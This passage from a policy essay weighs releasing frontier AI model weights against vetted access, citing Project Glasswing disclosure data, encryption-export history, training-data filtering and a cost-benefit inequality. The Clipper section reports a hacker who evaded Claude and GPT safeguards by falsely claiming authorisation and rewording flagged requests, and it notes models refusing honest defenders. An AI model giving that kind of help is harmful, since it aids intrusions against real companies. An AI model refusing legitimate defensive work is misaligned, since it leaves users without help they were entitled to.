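The Covid-19 vaccines support the second half of this. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, after the company tested it on tens of thousands of people. Vaccinating most of the population took many more months. A model that sped up the design would have saved very little of that time. Software also has slow steps after a fix is ready, but a browser can update itself overnight,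 which is far faster than a population can be vaccinated. If Amodei is right about how quickly an attacker could work, u is near zero for biology in the period that matters, and sharing more capability would help the attacker at every level.

The strongest objection is that Amodei may be overestimating how much a model would help an attacker. A model can supply information and correct mistakes, but somebody still has to grow and handle the organism, and laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. An attacker also needs materials, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what their customers request. If the practical work is the real obstacle, a model that supplies the knowledge adds less than its test scores suggest. Some defences, such as masks and filtered air, work against many airborne infections, so a country can prepare them before an attack without knowing which disease it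 will face. However, this objection is about the limits of present models, and Amodei's warning concerns more capable ones.

The evidence doesn't yet settle whether models meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule this out. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker than demonstrating one, though a company may reasonably take precautions in either case. Bengio and colleagues also note that models more often distinguish a test from ordinary use, which has made the tests less dependable. Anthropic's disclosure shows that some people try to get this kind of help, but CBS's account gives no sign that any of them made a weapon. AISI says its measurements of hacking shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about other abilities, so the lag of four to seven months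 may not hold for biology.

Amodei accepts that testing should decide such questions, as well as whether open-weight models pose a higher risk at all. Biology may be easier than software for developers of open weights in one respect, because they can leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data and most users would not miss it. Leaving it out would hurt some medical researchers, and it would not stop a well-funded group from adding the material back. Doing the same for software would mean removing the model's ability to find flaws, which the people who repair software need as much as attackers do.

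## Whether the benefits can be had without releasing the weights

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill from a model can still choose who uses the model. The US government made a similar choice in 1997, when it let banks offer customers abroad stronger encryption than other websites could.

### The exemption for banks

Strong encryption between a bank and its customers did little to hinder the police, because the bank kept records of transactions and would produce them for a court. The Commerce Department therefore allowed Netscape and Microsoft to export browsers that could use 128-bit keys with approved sites. The browser opened each connection with a weak export-grade key and read the site's certificate, a file that proves who runs the site. Companies such as VeriSign put a mark in the certificates of eligible banks. If the browser found the mark, it restarted the connection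 with a 128-bit key. The government later extended the scheme to insurers, medical organisations and online merchants.

Bank customers got this protection without applying for it or knowing the scheme existed. But it depended on the site. Someone in Paris could check a bank balance over a 128-bit connection and read e-mail in the same browser over a 40-bit one. A newspaper or a human-rights group couldn't get the mark, so its foreign readers had only weak encryption.

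The scheme was also easy to defeat, because the strong code was already on users' computers. A free Australian program called Fortify altered exported copies of Netscape to use strong keys with any site that supported them. The exemption therefore gave bank customers strong encryption but did little to keep it from anyone else.

### Project Glasswing

Vetted access to an AI model also favours approved organisations, but the model stays on the developer's machines, where a program like Fortify can't reach it. The best-studied example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It let twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its Daybreak programme and GPT-6 Cyber.

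Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, looked for Glasswing's effects in the public record of software flaws. He counted monthly disclosures from October 2025 to September 2026 by 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could join. Mosk compared how much each group's disclosures grew after the launch. The groups can start at different levels, but the comparison assumes that their disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing.

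Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm disclosed 29 flaws a month. Mosk estimates that access to the model added about 36 a month, a rise of about 120%. Disclosures of the most damaging kinds of flaw rose more, to about two and a half times the expected number. His estimate of the overall rise depends on which comparison he uses.

| Glasswing firms compared with | Months covered | Extra disclosures |
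|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 120% |
| The same firms, allowing for faster growth at Glasswing firms before the launch | January 2024 to September 2026 | About 100% |
| 27 better-known Chinese technology firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | No detectable change |

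The 26 non-Chinese firms, which include security companies, chip makers and banks, resemble the Glasswing firms more closely than most of the Chinese firms do. But Mosk had to end that comparison in May, because Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them. The Glasswing firms' lead over the Chinese firms was smaller in April and May than later, so the shorter period probably explains part of the difference between 40% and 120%. Anthropic had also given the model to more than 40 other unnamed organisations at launch, and if any of the 26 were among them, 40% is too low.

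A more serious problem is that Anthropic chose some of the world's largest software producers, with security teams ready to use the model, so their results are weak evidence of what a small company would have achieved. Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison, because on average they disclosed fewer than one flaw a month before the launch, and Chinese law limits what they may tell people abroad. Mosk found no sign that their disclosure practices changed around the launch, but large American firms may have been gaining more from other AI tools at the same time.

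Another reason for caution is that finds by the Glasswing firms' own staff account for only about a third of the rise in disclosures. At the average firm, staff found about 4 of the flaws published each month before the firm had access to Mythos Preview and 32 afterwards, which is the clearest sign that the model helped. But reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, although outside researchers couldn't use the model. Most of the extra outside reports came from people with no recorded finds in 2024, and publicly available AI tools may have helped them.

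Attackers don't seem to have exploited the additional flaws. Before the launch, 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws were exploited within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited hardly changed. Repairing the additional flaws may prevent later attacks, though Mosk couldn't yet show that it had.

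### People outside the programme

Customers of the Glasswing firms can benefit through software updates without using the model, much as bank customers benefited from the 1997 exemption. Firms outside the programme may also have gained a little, because outside researchers apparently moved to code where they faced less competition. Mosk estimates that researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. The absolute numbers are small, because most of these researchers report flaws only occasionally, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

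Firms without access to Mythos Preview could use open-weight models, but those were much weaker. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write working exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4.

Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and some maintainers asked it to slow down its reports, according to Mynavi News' *AnthropicのAI「Claude Mythos」、1カ月で1万件超の脆弱性発見 修正作業追いつかず* (2026). By 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 possible flaws. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck reviewed the 7,349 in its public ledger and found 5,276 that were genuine and distinct, of which 217 had a public fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded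 that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

Mosk, by contrast, found that vendors repaired flaws as quickly as before. But he could measure this only for flaws that someone had already repaired and disclosed, and large vendors employ engineers to repair flaws. Publishing the weights of Mythos Preview might have brought Stenberg many more reports to check.

Mosk's study is good evidence that large firms can get much of a model's defensive benefit while its developer keeps the weights private. It can't show how much more protection an open release would have given everyone else, or how many more attacks it would have led to.

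### Private hosting

If a customer can't send its records to a developer, the developer could install its model on machines reserved for that customer, perhaps in the customer's own building. Google, for example, offers its closed Gemini models on machines that don't need an internet connection.

To stop the customer from copying the weights, the developer can encrypt them so that only a particular chip can decrypt them. The chip keeps its memory encrypted and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. From this statement, the developer can check that the weights are going to the approved program, and the customer can check that the program is a version that doesn't send data out.

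Researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this kind, usually with physical access to the machine, which a customer hosting it would have. A single theft could permanently turn a closed model into an open-weight one. Private hosting also stops the developer from monitoring use and investigating attempts to bypass its safeguards. The arrangement therefore suits customers who can afford their own machines and whom the developer has already vetted.

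### Access for auditors

A developer could let outside auditors work with the weights on its premises, or let them submit programs that run on its machines and return only the results. Auditors could then record a model's activations or fine-tune a copy, as researchers do with open weights. They could also study the training data and training records, where they might find tampering that isn't apparent from the finished weights.

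The main weakness of giving outsiders access without releasing the weights is that the developer usually decides who gets it, what they may see and what they may publish. A law could give independent auditors a right of access and a right to publish, but it would be harder to reproduce the variety of people who examine a public model. Tse and colleagues count regulators, civil-society groups and other companies among those who can examine open weights, and a graduate student with an unusual idea can also download the model and try it.

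### Delayed release

Tse and colleagues also point out that a developer can publish the weights of a closed model later but can't make an open-weight model closed again. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore proposes releasing advanced models in stages and publishing their weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. Casper and colleagues add that giving people partial access first lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans.

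Z.ai tried a short version of this in August 2026, when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Inc. Russia reports that no Chinese developer had previously given security as a reason for delaying a release. Z.ai also offered free security audits and limited the model's most sensitive offensive functions to verified users. It could enforce that limit on its own service, but not on copies that people downloaded later.

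Two weeks is short compared with the time repairs take. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws found by outside researchers to software vendors, records when it reports each one and when the vendor fixes it. Before they got access to Mythos Preview, the Glasswing vendors had fixed only 28% of these flaws within 90 days of the report, over the period Mosk studied.

Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. A Californian security company found it with an OpenAI model in August and told PHP's developers. The developers had a fix ready by late October, but attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaw days earlier. A week after the public announcement, operators had patched just over a quarter of the exposed services in the United States and 4% of those in China.

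A useful delay would therefore probably last months, during which the developer would have to give vetted defenders access to the model so they could find and repair flaws. The delay would also work only if other developers waited. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could publish a model sooner if it had never learned the most dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering the training data of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues, who include the study's leader, Kyle O'Brien, report that filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training and greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological risks. It also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, but someone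 who already had it might include it in a question.

Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a version of it was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and say that developers publish too little about their filtering for a precise comparison. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending computers.

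A developer that also wanted to serve medical researchers who need the filtered material would have to train a second complete model at great expense. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to get both versions from a single training run. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic, which provided computing for some of the experiments. Amodei's July statement, published by Anthropic, mentions the research as possibly promising for open weights.

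The model they modified has many layers, each with a large block of weights. Roland and colleagues add several much smaller blocks to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. With N blocks, the combined output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the input to the blocks, E₁ is the large block's calculation, and E₂ to E_N are the small blocks' calculations. Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off, and the large block is always on. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology block is also on. This training always adjusts the virology block but only sometimes adjusts the rest of the model, so most of what the model learns about virology goes into that block. The developer can keep the block for approved users and delete it from the published version. Fortify could unlock the strong encryption in an exported browser because the code was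 still there, but nobody can switch on a deleted block.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on models with 800 million weights and four subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp). One modular model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much computing to train. When only half of the training text had subject labels, the modular model did better than filtering, scoring 0.60 on subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for the filtered models. A score of 0.60 means that a model predicts text about a subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. In tests with fully labelled text, the method performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, and larger models were relatively worse at the removed subjects.

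GLM-5.2 is about 150 times larger than the largest of these models, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the method works at that scale or survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. Their simulated attacker retrained the model on only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more.

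The method may be less useful for cybersecurity than for virology. The cybersecurity block learned from academic papers, while ordinary program code remained in the general training data. Mosk notes that Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws, and that the skill came from better reasoning about code and greater independence. A model could lose what it learned from the papers and still keep most of that skill.

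### The Clipper comparison

Supporters of open weights sometimes compare safeguards on hosted models with the Clipper chip. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, argues that criminals and hostile states were never going to use a chip that the government could unlock. It calls safety rules that restrict only defenders "friendly fire". Hugging Face's investigation supports this argument, because hosted models refused much of the investigative work while the attackers faced no such restrictions.

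*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little apparent skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to help him break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was authorised to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he continued after rewording them. Students defending real systems met more refusals when they told models that they were authorised. This supports the comparison with encryption, because the safeguards obstructed honest users while letting a criminal through, much as Coin Center fears. But the case also undermines the comparison, because the criminal chose closed models with safeguards, contrary to the prediction about Clipper, and the developers could at least have closed his accounts on a hosted service.

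Uren concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors will fail and that governments should concentrate on protecting computer systems. The case doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the models relied on what the hacker said about himself, whereas vetted access requires someone to check such claims.

The Clipper comparison fails on the harm done to users. A Clipper telephone gave outsiders a way to decrypt the owner's calls, whereas a model's refusal doesn't expose the user's data, and a refused user can take the work elsewhere, as Hugging Face did. The alternatives also differ in quality. A criminal who avoided Clipper could use PGP, which was at least as strong, but an attacker who switches from the best closed model to an open-weight one currently gets a weaker tool.

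The closest thing to escrow in a hosted AI service is the provider's record of its customers' requests, which someone could steal. But a provider can keep such records even if its model never refuses a request, and a privately hosted model can refuse requests without the provider keeping any records. The 1997 bank exemption is a better comparison for vetted access than Clipper, because it gave approved institutions full-strength encryption and left other people with weaker encryption.

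### Which benefits can be separated

Much of the defensive benefit is available without releasing the weights when software updates itself. This is harder when an organisation must investigate its own network, because it needs either a model it can run itself or access approved before an emergency. Developers could serve many such organisations by vetting them in advance, provided they included small ones, but some will still be left out, as small websites were in 1997.

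Most of the privacy benefit can also be had without releasing a frontier model's weights. Private hosting can keep a bank's records inside the bank, at extra cost. A clinic that wants to summarise patients' letters doesn't need a model that can break into a company, so it could use a less capable open-weight model that adds little danger. The difficulty arises when a user needs both a frontier model's hacking ability and complete privacy from its developer.

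The benefits of inspection can be had without releasing the weights if auditors have full access and may publish what they find, but few developers offer that today. Public weights would still attract a wider range of examiners. Researchers who want to understand language models in general can often use weaker open-weight models, though what they learn may not apply to the most capable closed ones.

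Independence is the hardest benefit to provide without releasing the weights, since a customer isn't independent of a developer that can end access. The Fable 5 suspension showed how quickly that can happen. A customer could ask that a custodian in its own country hold a copy of the weights and release it if the service stopped. Companies already make such arrangements for source code. But the custodian's copy would attract thieves, and the developer's government might forbid the export. This option would offer some protection against a developer's bankruptcy but little against an order like the one of 12 June.

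### When the separable part is enough

The inequality from the encryption debate, rH > (1 − s)B, shows how much of the benefit has to survive. For a given harm H, benefit B and share of harm prevented r, withholding the weights is the better choice when the surviving share of the benefit satisfies

s > 1 − rH/B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 100, H is 60 and r is 0.5. Withholding the weights then prevents 30 units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if it destroys fewer than 30 units of benefit, which requires s to exceed 0.7. If H is 200 instead, withholding them prevents 100 units of harm and is worthwhile at any s above zero. The table shows what happens if r falls to 0.1, perhaps because most attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

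| Harm of free release | s needed if r = 0.5 | s needed if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| H = 60 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.94 |
| H = 200 | Above 0 | Above 0.8 |

A low r can make free release the better choice even when a technology does more harm than good. Suppose that the benefit is 100, H is 200, and half of the benefit survives when the weights are withheld. Free release leaves society with 100 − 200 = −100. If r is 0.5, withholding the weights gives 50 − 100 = −50, which is better. If r is 0.1, it gives 50 − 180 = −130, which is worse, because defenders lose half of their protection and attackers lose very little.

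The reason r is low also matters. Suppose that a model would be useful for two years and that another developer publishes an equally good one after six months. If the harm is spread evenly over the two years, withholding the first model can prevent at most a quarter of it. But defenders can download the rival model too, so they also lose benefits only during those six months. If half of the benefit survives during that time and all of it afterwards, s over the two years is 0.875. With H at 60 and r at 0.25, withholding the weights is better if s exceeds 0.85, so it is slightly better here. Withholding can therefore be worthwhile even if its effect is temporary.

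For biology, filtering out a narrow set of dangerous material could keep s close to 1. With s at 0.98, B at 100 and H at 60, filtering would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about 3% of the harm. This assumes the filter spares most of what medical researchers need.

For hacking, s depends on how widely developers extend vetted access, and r depends on whether other developers publish equally capable models. A ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models would do worst on both measures, because r would be close to zero and companies that obeyed would lose a tool that their attackers still had.
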